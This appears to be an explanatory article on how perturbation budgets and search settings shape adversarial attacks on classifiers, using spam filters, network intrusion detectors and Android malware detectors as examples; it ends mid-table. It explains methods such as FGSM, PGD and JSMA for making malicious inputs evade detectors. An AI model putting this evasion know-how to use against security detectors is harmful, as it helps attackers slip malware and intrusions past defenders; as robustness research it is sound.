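# How perturbation settings determine the success of adversarial attacks on classifiers

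## What settings does an attack on a classifier have?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or "cat" or "dog" to a photo. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the first such work to 2004, when researchers found that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email got it past a simple filter while leaving it readable. About ten years later, other researchers found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition, and the subject became famous.

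Whether an attack succeeds depends on both the classifier and the settings the attacker picks. Some settings determine what the attacker may change, and together they make up the perturbation budget. The others, called search settings, determine how hard and how well the attack looks for a harmful change within that budget. Both kinds affect the reported success rate, so a reader can't tell from that rate alone which kind produced it.

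### A detector and an altered flow

Most classifiers in computer security are detectors, which label an input malicious or benign by comparing a score with a threshold. A network intrusion detector, for example, classifies flows. A flow is the traffic of one connection between two machines, summarized as a list of numbers (the feature vector) such as how many packets each side sent, how large they were and how much time passed between them. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four such detectors on flows with 82 features each. The attacker wants a flow that still carries out the attack but scores below the threshold.

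Packet counts and time gaps have different units, so designers first put the features on a common scale, often 0 to 1. The table shows an invented detector with five such features. Its score is the sum of each feature times its weight, and it flags any flow that scores 0.50 or more.

| Feature, scaled to 0–1 | Under the attacker's control? | Weight | Original flow | Altered flow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
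| Packets the attacker sends | yes | +0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Mean gap between those packets | yes | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Packets the server sends back | no | +0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Mean size of the server's packets | no | +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Server's initial window size | no | +0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.78** | **0.40** | **−0.38** |

By sending fewer packets, further apart, the attacker takes the flow from 0.78 to 0.40, and the detector lets it through.

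### The budget

We can measure the size of that change with several norms. A norm is a way of reducing a list of changes to one number.

- The ℓ0 measure counts the features that changed: here 2. Divided by the five features in the vector, that gives a share of changed features of 40%.
- The ℓ∞ measure takes the largest single change: here 0.40. A limit on it is the amount per feature, written ε.
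- The ℓ2 measure is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50.

An attack budget such as 0.1 means little without the norm and the scale of the features. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) sets out the inequalities that link the norms. They imply that the ℓ2 length of a change is between its ℓ∞ size and √d times that size, where d is the number of features. With 82 features, an attack that may change every feature by 0.1 can therefore move an ℓ2 distance of about 0.9. Zaro's detectors use features on a standardised logarithmic scale, where a step of 0.2 multiplies a typical feature by about 1.9. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same step would be a fifth of the feature's range.

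An attack's budget also includes which features the attacker may change. Under Zaro's rule, an attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the network protocol frames the exchange. This allows changes to at most 42 of the 82 features, or 51%. An attack that evaded the classifier after altering six features would have changed 7%. A percentage is hard to use if the report doesn't state whether it counts the features an attack may change or the ones it did change. After each change, Zaro's code repairs the flow by clipping values to the range seen in training, rounding whole-number features and putting every minimum, mean and maximum back in order.

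Many attacks limit only one of these quantities. The saliency-map attack has one setting for the size of each step and another for the maximum share of features it can change.

### The search

An attacker's power within a given budget depends first on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute how the score changes with each feature. In a query-based attack, the attacker can learn about the model only by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a substitute model to compute a change to the input, then applies that change to the target, hoping that both models make similar mistakes.

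The simplest white-box method needs one calculation. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output for input x moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which each feature should move to raise the loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of the gradient and moving every feature by the full allowance:

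x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. For the invented detector, it lowers the packet count by ε and raises the gap by ε, which cuts the score by (0.6 + 0.5)ε. The flow's score has to fall by slightly more than 0.28, so the method succeeds once ε passes about 0.255. No other attack under an ℓ∞ limit could succeed with a smaller ε, because the score is a weighted sum and its gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point for logistic regression, a classifier built on such a sum. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised to 99%.

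Neural networks bend. A gradient taken at the starting point can be a poor guide to what happens a distance ε away, so it pays to take small steps and look again after each one. That is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool for both attacking and training networks:

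xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the nearest permitted point whenever a step takes it outside the budget. PGD's search settings include the step size, the number of steps, the loss function, and the number of restarts from random points inside the budget. A bad combination can leave part of the budget unused. For example, ten steps of 0.01 from the original input can't change any feature by more than 0.1, even if ε is larger.

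Neither method works directly on a random forest or another ensemble of decision trees. The score of such a model is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the split points, so it has no useful gradient. Zaro therefore used a query-based search that visits the modifiable features in random order, tries adding or subtracting the full ε, and keeps whichever change lowers the score. Because this search tries only the two ends of the allowed interval, it can miss a dip in the score between them. Zaro added a second search that reads the split points from the trees and tries values just either side of them. Both searches had the same budget and differed only in which values they tried. In this case the second search made almost no difference. At ε = 0.2, the random forest detected 99.8% of attacked flows under the first search and 99.7% under the second.

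### The numbers that come out

The natural result to report for a detector is the detection rate, the share of malicious inputs that it flags. This rate is meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. Lowering the invented detector's threshold from 0.50 to 0.39 would let it catch the altered flow, but it would also cause more false alarms and make the detector no more robust. Zaro set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of benign flows set aside for the purpose, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. When Zaro tested three of the detectors on traffic captured later than the training data, the measured rate was between 1.4% and 1.6%.

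Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, but its value depends on whether inputs misclassified before the attack are included. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 malicious flows before any attack, and an attack then gets 190 of the other 950 past it. The success rate is 20% counting only the flows the detector originally caught, and 24% counting all malicious flows. Both conventions are defensible. Göpfert and colleagues define one measure that includes inputs misclassified from the outset and another that counts only inputs whose label a small change can flip.

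Work on images mostly reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. If every input in the test is malicious, robust accuracy equals the detection rate under attack, which is 76% in the example just given.

### The robustness curve

Each of these numbers belongs to one budget. Repeating the measurement over a range of budgets gives a robustness curve, and there is a neat way to define it without mentioning any particular attack. For every input x there is some smallest perturbation δ*(x) that makes the classifier err. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve as

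ρ(ε) = the share of inputs for which ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε

where the bars stand for whichever norm is in use. An input that the classifier gets wrong unaided has a smallest perturbation of zero, so ρ(0) is the ordinary accuracy. From there the curve can only fall or stay level. How fast it falls differs from model to model, and two curves can cross, in which case the ranking of the models depends on the budget.

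δ*(x) is usually unknown. An attack that finds a successful change of size 0.4 shows only that the smallest one is no larger than 0.4. The alteration in the table has an ℓ∞ size of 0.40, although about 0.255 would have been enough. A curve drawn from that alteration would count the flow as detected at ε = 0.3, even though an attacker with that budget can get it through. Similarly, when an attack with a fixed budget fails, the input is counted as robust even if a successful change exists within the budget. Because an incomplete search can only miss evasions, the error always makes the classifier look more robust than it is. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on ρ(ε). *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, also describes its robust-accuracy figures as upper bounds.

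Scionis and colleagues recommend running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each input, which tightens the bound but doesn't make it exact. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered closely, which is decent evidence that gradient methods would find little more there. They still conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Certainty is possible only for models simple enough to solve exactly, such as the weighted sum and some tree ensembles. Zaro confirmed the high scores of the two tree-based detectors by posing evasion as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which exact solvers exist.

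Biggio and Roli recount a case in which the bound was very loose. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They suspected that the detector's nonlinear scoring made it robust. Biggio and Roli attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient-based attack against nonlinear PDF detectors and found them vulnerable.

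### Where the curves came from

The habit of plotting performance against the size of the attack comes from spam filtering and intrusion detection. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in April 2014) compares eight spam filters to decide which one to deploy. The candidates were two kinds of linear classifier, each with four vocabulary sizes. On unaltered email they performed almost identically, so a test without an attack would have given no reason to prefer any of them. A simulated spammer then inserted or disguised up to a set number of words per message, starting with the words that carried the most weight, and the researchers raised that number step by step. Differences between the filters then appeared. A logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed ahead at every budget, but by 30 to 50 changed words every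 spam message got past every filter.

*Wild Patterns* applied these plots, under the name of security evaluation curves, to deep networks. Biggio and Roli object to attacks that stop at the smallest successful change (minimum-norm attacks), because they argue that a real attacker would use the whole budget to be misclassified as confidently as possible. Scionis and colleagues build their entire method on minimum-norm attacks. If the attacker has the target model itself, the smallest distances are enough to draw ρ(ε), because a successful change of size 0.2 also fits every larger budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that sorting these distances gives the whole curve from a single run, whereas a fixed-budget attack naively needs a new run for each point. Biggio and Roli's objection is stronger for transfer attacks, because a change that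 only just fools the substitute may well fail on the target.

The phrase "attack strength" also comes from the early papers, and it has two meanings. Biggio and Roli use it for the amount of change the attacker may make. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses it for the number of iterations or queries the attack may use, and plots accuracy against the perturbation budget on one curve and against "attack strength" on another. A graph with "attack strength" on its horizontal axis could therefore show either a budget or a search setting.

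## How do the number of changed features and the size of each change trade off?

An attacker can often compensate for a limit on the number of changed features by making each change larger, or for a limit on the size of each change by changing more features. The rate of this tradeoff depends on the detector, and a short calculation gives it exactly if the detector's score is a weighted sum of the features.

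### The exchange rate for a weighted sum

Take a detector with the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and suppose it flags an input whenever the score is above 0. For a flagged input, f(x) is also the margin, the amount by which the attacker has to lower the score. The attacker adds a change δ that alters at most k features, each by at most ε. The score falls by −w·δ, and

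−w·δ ≤ Σ |wᵢ| |δᵢ| ≤ ε · Sₖ

where Sₖ is the sum of the k largest absolute weights. The attacker reaches this maximum by picking the k features with the largest weights and moving each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Evasion is therefore possible exactly when

ε ≥ f(x) / Sₖ

The earlier FGSM calculation was a case of this, with two usable weights.

Two invented detectors each have eight features and a margin of 1.2. The uneven detector has weights of 4, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The even detector has eight weights of 1.25. Both sets of weights add up to 10.

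| Features changed (k) | Sₖ, uneven | ε needed, uneven | Sₖ, even | ε needed, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.12 |

If the attacker may change every feature, the two detectors withstand changes of the same size, and a test with FGSM would rate them as equally robust. The even detector withstands a change more than three times as large as the other does when the attacker may change only one feature. For a given total weight, no arrangement is more robust than the even one, whatever number k of features the attacker may change, because the k largest weights always add up to at least k times the average weight.

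The table also shows that changing more features brings diminishing returns. Each added feature has a weight no larger than the one before, so doubling k at best halves ε, and only the even detector allows that rate at every step. On the uneven detector, going from one feature to eight cuts ε by a factor of only 2.5 and raises the total change, k·ε, from 0.30 to 0.96. Changing only the heaviest feature therefore keeps the total change smallest, while spreading the change across more features reduces the largest single change.

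### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that every feature can move by ε. A feature that is only rᵢ away from the end of its range can contribute no more than |wᵢ|·rᵢ, however large ε is. Such limits mostly hurt attacks that rely on a few large changes. Suppose the heaviest feature of the uneven detector is 0.1 from its limit, so that changing it can lower the score by at most 0.4. A one-feature attack now does better with the feature of weight 2 and needs an ε of 0.60, twice what it needed before. For an eight-feature attack, the required ε rises only from 0.12 to about 0.13.

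Features that the attacker can't change drop out of the sum, so the weight on them doesn't help an attack. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give round-trip times as an example. If the attacker can't change the most heavily weighted feature of each invented detector, attacks on up to three features still need less change against the uneven detector. Attacks on four or more need less against the even one, and an attack on all seven remaining features needs about 0.14 against the even detector and 0.20 against the uneven one. So spreading the weights evenly is a good defence only if the attacker can alter all the features about equally well.

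Neural networks have curved decision boundaries. The gradient takes the place of the weights in the formula, and it changes as the input moves, so the formula is least reliable for attacks that change a few features by a large amount. Two features may also have a much larger effect together than separately. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces CornerSearch, a search designed for this situation that uses no gradients. It sets one pixel at a time to extreme colours and ranks these changes by their effect on the classifier's output. It then tries random combinations that favour the highest-ranked changes, increasing the number of pixels until the label changes. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 1,024 pixels each, its successful attacks changed a median of 2 pixels. The saliency-map attack, which picks pixels greedily from gradients,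 changed a median of 47 on the same network, so a greedy search can change far more features than necessary.

In a decision tree, the number of changed features and the size of each change don't trade off smoothly. At each branch, the tree checks whether a feature is above a threshold called a split point, such as 0.35 for the mean gap between packets. Lowering the gap from 0.50 to 0.36 doesn't change the score. Lowering it to 0.34 may send the flow down another branch, but lowering it further does nothing until it crosses another split point. Suppose every feature of a flow is at least 0.20 from its nearest split point. With ε = 0.19, changing all the features achieves nothing, while with ε = 0.21, changing one might be enough. Changing more features therefore can't make up for an ε that is too small. An ensemble of hundreds of trees has many more split points, so its score still changes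 in steps, but smaller ones. This is why Zaro's second search tried values just either side of the split points.

Some indirect evidence suggests that changes computed on smooth models tend to stop short of a decision tree's split points. Sheatsley and colleagues computed changes on neural networks and then tested the successful ones on other kinds of model. On UNSW-NB15, a set of simulated network traffic, 53% to 72% of these changes also fooled a logistic regression, depending on the neural network, but only 8% to 29% fooled a decision tree. However, the rates were also fairly low (25% to 53%) for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no such split points. The tree may simply have relied on different features from the networks.

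### When the attacker doesn't choose the features

Sₖ applies to an attacker who picks the best features. The results differ if the attacker can change only one feature, chosen at random. For the uneven detector, an ε of 0.30 is enough if that feature is the heaviest, and 0.60 if it is the second heaviest. The other six would have to move by 1.2 or 2.4, which is impossible on a 0-to-1 scale, so the attack fails in six cases out of eight. The even detector can be evaded at 0.96 with any feature. The uneven detector is therefore usually harder to evade than the even one when the feature is random, although it is easier when the attacker chooses.

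Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general result about restrictions imposed at random. They confined the attacker to a random subspace of m dimensions, meaning all the changes that can be built by combining m randomly drawn directions, and let the attacker find the smallest successful change within it. The Euclidean length of that change is larger than the length of the best unrestricted change by a factor of about

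√(d/m)

where d is again the number of features. For a linear classifier the reason is fairly simple. The shortest unrestricted change has length f(x)/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. Inside the subspace, only the part of w that lies in the subspace helps, and a random subspace captures on average a share m/d of the squared length of w. If the attacker has 1% of the dimensions, the change has to be about 10 times as long. An image classifier that fails after an invisibly small change may therefore still fail after a very small one when the attacker has lost 99% of its freedom.

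The factor √(d/m) is approximate and holds with high probability over the random choice of subspace. The approximation improves as m grows. In the setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot, the true factor for a linear classifier is within about 15% of √(d/m) once m reaches 250. For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem also requires smooth boundaries that bend little near the input. Roughly, the curvature times the distance to the boundary must not exceed 0.2·m/d. When m/d = 1/100, the radius of curvature must be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary, and the theorem then allows a factor between about 0.9 and 1.5 times √(d/m).

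The networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested behaved as if they met this condition, although it seems strict for a neural network. They measured the factor on 1,000 images for each of four image classifiers. With 1% of the dimensions, it averaged between 10.4 and 11.0, compared with the predicted 10.

The formula √(d/m) can be wrong for a random set of features, though. A random direction mixes a little of every feature, so every random subspace captures some of the heavy weights, whereas a random set of features may miss them entirely. The formula is exact for the even detector, where an attacker who can change only two of the eight features needs a change of length 0.68 instead of 0.34. For the uneven detector, the best unrestricted change has length 0.25. An attacker limited to the features of weight 4 and 2 needs only slightly more, 0.27. With two features of weight 0.5, the attacker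 needs 1.70, which would push both feature values outside the 0-to-1 scale.

The size of the trade-off also depends on the norm. When the attacker of the even detector changes two features instead of eight, the Euclidean length of the change doubles, but the amount per feature quadruples, from 0.12 to 0.48. With an evenly weighted detector, changing only 1% of the features would require a change 10 times as long and an ε 100 times as large as changing all of them.

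Sheatsley and colleagues tested how well an attack works when it can change only a random subset of features. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, a widely used dataset of network connections with 41 features each, and locked randomly chosen features so the attack could not change them. They used a version of the saliency-map attack that could raise or lower a feature but had to respect the rules of the network protocols, such as which services run over which protocol. For each number of locked features, they tried up to 1,500 random selections on the same 317 malicious connections, for a total of about 17.7 million attacks. The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker could change only about 12 features, or 29% of the total. With five random features, or 12%, it was just under 50%.

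These shares count the features that the attack was allowed to change, but it needed to change fewer. On one of their networks, with no features locked, the attack changed an average of about four of the 123 inputs, counting each category as a separate yes-or-no input.

A crude model reproduces the five-feature result. If 5 of the 41 features were each sufficient for evasion, a random set of five would include at least one of them 50% of the time, and a random set of twelve would do so 84% of the time. The real features presumably work in combination, but the calculation suggests that the detector's weakness involved more than one or two of them. Sheatsley and colleagues agree, and doubt that removing the most lopsided features would help much. Their test may understate the danger, because they picked the connections that the network had classified most confidently.

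The experiment didn't vary how much each feature could change. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that limits on the size of each change come from work on images, where they approximate what a person would notice, and that the number of features the attacker controls is a more useful measure for network traffic. That is a reasonable argument for reporting the number of features, but an attacker who has to keep a connection working may also be unable to change a feature by much, so the 50% figure could be too high for that attacker.

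### Forcing the attacker to change more features

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) based a defence on the arithmetic of Sₖ and applied it to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin checks each app for a long list of items, such as permissions, system calls and web addresses. A linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), then adds up the weights of the items present. Each feature is 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is absent, so every change has size 1, and the attacker can choose only which features to change and how many.

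Demontis and colleagues show that the score can fall by at most Sₖ/k per changed feature, which is never more than the largest single weight. They therefore retrained the SVM with an upper and a lower bound on every weight, which tends to make the score depend on many features, and called the result Sec-SVM. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), a study of attacks on working malware, re-implemented the method by clipping the weights at each training step.

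For the test, Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 most informative features and assumed the attacker knows every weight. The attack goes through the features from the largest weight to the smallest and flips each one if doing so lowers the score. It never removes anything from the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, because the app needs those entries to work.

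At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features for the ordinary SVM and after fifteen for Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so two changes could lower the ordinary SVM's score by up to about 5, and fifteen changes could lower Sec-SVM's score by up to about 7.5.

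The defence slightly lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware, and it made the classifier use many more features, so its decisions are harder to summarise. An attacker who changes enough features can still make a malicious app's feature list almost identical to a benign one. No classifier using those features could then separate the two, whatever its weights, although the altered app might no longer run.

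*Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, by McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues, seems at first to contradict this. They trained detectors of denial-of-service traffic with different numbers of features and attacked them with FGSM. The more features a detector used, the smaller the change a successful attack tended to need, so the researchers recommend using fewer.

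The two results are consistent because they involve different values of k. FGSM changes every feature, so k = d, and each additional weighted feature adds to the sum of the weights. Spreading the weight evenly therefore gives no protection. Demontis and colleagues kept the number of available features fixed, spread the weight among them and studied attacks that change only a few. McCarthy and colleagues also found an exception to their own trend. Adding the total time between forward packets, a strong sign of this kind of attack, increased the size of the change needed. This is probably because an informative feature raises the margin f(x) in the formula as well as the sum of the weights.

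### Limiting the count and the amount together

If an attack on an image is limited only in how many pixels it can change, it may turn a few from black to white, which is easy to see. If only the size of each change is limited, it may alter every pixel slightly, which Croce and Hein consider unrealistic. They built attacks that obey both limits.

One of them adapts PGD. Its projection finds the nearest image within both limits in three steps:

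1. Clip every pixel to its permitted interval, for instance within ε of its original value.
2. For each pixel, calculate how much closer the image stays to the result of the gradient step if the pixel keeps its clipped change than if it goes back to its original value.
3. Keep the changes to the k pixels with the largest benefit, and restore all the others.

The intervals can differ from pixel to pixel. Croce and Hein's preferred version allows larger changes where neighbouring pixels vary a lot and none where the colour is uniform, because people notice changes in uniform areas. For a linear detector with a separate limit εᵢ for each feature, the sum of the k largest values of |wᵢ|·εᵢ would replace ε·Sₖ.

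When the size of each change is limited, the attacker has to change more pixels. In one illustration, an attack without such a limit changes 0.04% of the pixels, and an attack with one changes 2.7%. On an image of 50,176 pixels, the size used for larger photographs, that would be about 20 pixels and about 1,350. This is a single image, but the averages show the same pattern. An undefended CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of only 2.2% when CornerSearch could change 10 pixels freely. When the attacker could change 100 pixels but had to stay within contrast-dependent limits, the most successful attack left robust accuracy at 27.6%.

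A defence that works against one combination of number and size of changes may fail against another. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on images with small changes to every pixel. Its robust accuracy was 88.2% when up to 50 pixels could be changed within contrast-dependent limits. When the CornerSearch attack could change 15 pixels by any amount, robust accuracy fell to zero, below the 9.2% of an undefended network under the same attack.

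CornerSearch needs 401,408 queries just to rank the pixels of a full-sized photograph. *Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced another query-based attack that limits the number of changed pixels, and reports higher success with far fewer queries.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, fixed the ℓ1 size of the change, which is the sum of all the absolute changes, and then lowered the cap on any single change. A lower cap forces the attack to spread the same total over more pixel values. They ran three attacks on six combinations of image data and undefended network, and measured success only on images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. In each of the 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate under some cap of 32/255 (about 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale) or lower. At the lowest such cap for each case,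 the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change shrank by 80%. The change also spread over nearly three times as many values, by a measure that gives less weight to values that hardly move.

So these attacks mostly didn't need their large changes. An attack may succeed under a tight cap because it had budget to spare or because the classifier is sensitive to many features. The invented detectors illustrate one case each. On the uneven detector, an attack with a total budget of 0.6 can lower the score by 2.4 if it changes only one feature, or by 1.2 if it spreads the budget equally over the four features with the largest weights. Both are enough to overcome the margin of 1.2, so the attack still succeeds under the cap, but only because it had twice the budget it needed without the cap. On the even detector, the cap doesn't affect the fall in score because every feature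 has the same weight. In most of the 18 cases, the uncapped attack succeeded on about 90% of images or more, so spare budget probably explains part of the result.

Results varied more for networks trained to resist attacks. For two networks trained against small changes to every pixel, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success at every cap tried. That makes sense if the training removed most of the weakness to small, widespread changes but left some weakness to large ones.

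Shirian and colleagues also show that the attack has to enforce both limits during the search. On one CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, an attack that respected the cap at every step succeeded on about 92% of images. The same attack succeeded on only 47% when it ran without the cap and the large changes were trimmed afterwards. For another attack, the success rate fell from 92% to 4%. Trimming removes part of the change after the search has ended, so the attack can't compensate by changing the image elsewhere.

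Even a careful search can miss changes that would fool the classifier. Against one network for large photographs, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap on the size of each change and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search could have made any change that the capped search could, so it must have missed some that worked.

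## What happens when both settings of the saliency-map attack are varied?

Larger settings don't always make the saliency-map attack stronger. In one experiment on power-system data, a random forest flagged 56% of the attacked inputs under moderate settings and 95% under much larger ones.

### How the attack works

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how fast the model's output for each label changes as each input feature increases. The saliency map uses these derivatives to rate how much changing each feature would help the attacker.

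Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe the version in their open-source library of attacks and defences. The attacker first picks the label y that they want the model to give, which for a detector is "benign". Let F_y(x) be the probability the model assigns to that label, and d the number of features. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. If the model already gives the label y, stop.
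2. For every pair of features i and j that are still below their maximum, compute α = ∂F_y/∂xᵢ + ∂F_y/∂xⱼ, and let β be the same sum for all the other labels together. Ignore pairs unless α is positive and β is negative. Among the rest, pick the pair with the largest |α·β|.
3. Add the pair to the list of changed features. If the list is now longer than γ·d, rounded down, stop without making this change.
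4. Raise both features by θ, or to their maximum if that is closer, and go back to step 1.

The attack also fails if no pair qualifies or fewer than two features can still be changed. A negative θ makes the attack lower features instead of raising them, so a single run can't do both. The modified attack that Sheatsley and colleagues used on network connections could raise some features and lower others in the same run.

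The attack rates pairs of features because, as *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) explains, the two conditions are too strict for single features. How much the pairing matters depends on the implementation. Some implementations use the model's output probabilities, which add up to 1, so β is always −α and the attack takes the two features with the largest derivatives of F_y. Others use the raw scores that the model later converts into probabilities. These scores have no fixed total, so a single feature can easily meet one condition and fail the other.

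The invented detector with five features makes the steps concrete. It flags a flow that scores 0.50 or more, and the original flow scores 0.78. Suppose its probability of "benign" rises smoothly as the score falls. Raising the gap between packets is then the only increase that helps, since every other feature has a positive weight. The attack still has to pick a partner for it, and takes one of the two features with a weight of only 0.1. With θ = 0.2, it proceeds like this:

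| Step | Features raised | Score | Features changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.78 | 0 |
| 1 | Gap to 0.30, server's packet size to 0.80 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 2 | Gap to 0.50, server's packet size to 1.00 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 3 | Gap to 0.70, server's window size to 0.40 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 4 | Gap to 0.90, server's window size to 0.60 | 0.46 | 3 |

The attack succeeds after changing three of the five features, so γ must be at least 0.6. With γ = 0.4, it would stop after the second step with the flow still flagged. Raising only the gap, to 0.70, would have been enough, since that gives a score of 0.48. The other two changes made the score worse, and they altered features that only the server controls, which this version of the attack does not prohibit.

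### Permitted and realised changes

θ is the size of one step. In the example it was 0.2, but the gap rose by 0.8 because the attack picked it four times. A feature stays available until it reaches its maximum, so the only limit on its total change is the feature's own range. In this version of JSMA, θ is therefore a search setting, and γ is the perturbation budget. A version that dropped each feature from the search after one move would turn θ into a cap as well, so it matters which implementation a researcher used.

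A larger θ can help or hurt the attack. With θ = 0.9, the first step in the example would move both the gap and the server's packet size to 1.00, which would bring the score to 0.37. The attack would succeed after changing two features, so it would work at γ = 0.4, where it failed with θ = 0.2.

γ is the maximum share of features that the attack may change. The share it does change is often much smaller, because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. It can also be zero. Because the attack adds features in pairs, a limit that rounds down to one feature allows no change at all. With 41 features, that applies to any γ below about 4.9%.

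Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, report both shares. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. They counted each colour value as a feature, so each image had 3,072. They ran 90 attacks at each γ, trying to make the network give each of ten images each of the nine wrong labels.

| Permitted share (γ) | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
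|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 33% | 58% | 81% | 86% | 89% |
| Share changed, all attacks | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Share changed, successful attacks | 0.19% | 0.51% | 0.99% | 1.14% | 1.28% |

At γ = 5%, the attack could change up to 153 values per image. This limit is almost three times the average number it changed, which was about 55 across all attempts and about 39 in successful ones. The success rates include images that the network had already misclassified. They are also fairly rough. When Galloway and colleagues repeated the test at γ = 1% with 100 images, the success rate was 28.4% instead of 33%.

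The best-known figure for JSMA is the share of features the attack actually changed. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Papernot and colleagues reached a 97% success rate while changing an average of 4.02% of the features, or about 32 pixels in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

The successful attacks in the table changed more values on average as γ rose, because the larger budget let the attack succeed on harder cases. γ only sets when an unsuccessful attack stops. With θ fixed, an attack with γ = 5% makes the same changes in the same order as one with γ = 1%, and continues if those changes haven't worked. A single run at γ = 5% would therefore have given all five success rates, if it had recorded how many features each successful attack changed.

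For a fixed θ, success on the attacked model therefore can't fall as γ rises. This isn't guaranteed when θ changes, or on a second model that wasn't used in the search.

### A sweep on power-system data

Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, varied θ and γ together in a transfer attack. Their data came from a scaled-down power system, built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which relays open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. Each data point has 128 features. Four measuring units supply 29 each, mostly voltages and currents, and the other 12 come from logs. The dataset contains 55,663 malicious points and 22,714 benign ones. Anthi and colleagues trained their detectors on a random 60% of the data and kept the rest for testing.

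Anthi and colleagues assumed an insider who has the data and knows the features but doesn't know the detector. This attacker trains a neural network as a substitute for the detector and runs JSMA on it. The two target detectors were a random forest and J48, a single decision tree. For each of many combinations of θ and γ, with values from 0.1 to 0.9, they altered every malicious test point and mixed the results with the unaltered benign points.

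Anthi and colleagues reported an F1 score for each combination of settings. For one label, this score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of points given the label that should have it) and recall (the share of points that should have the label and are given it). They averaged the two labels' scores, weighted by label frequency. This average mixes evasion with false alarms, so it is a poor measure of an attack that alters only malicious points. For a few combinations, they also printed confusion matrices, which count right and wrong answers for each label. Detection rates can be calculated directly from these matrices.

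The table gives the rates from this preprint and from the journal version, which Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) published under the same title with a new test set.

| Version and detector | Setting | Malicious points flagged | Benign points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, random forest | θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4 | 56% | 68% |
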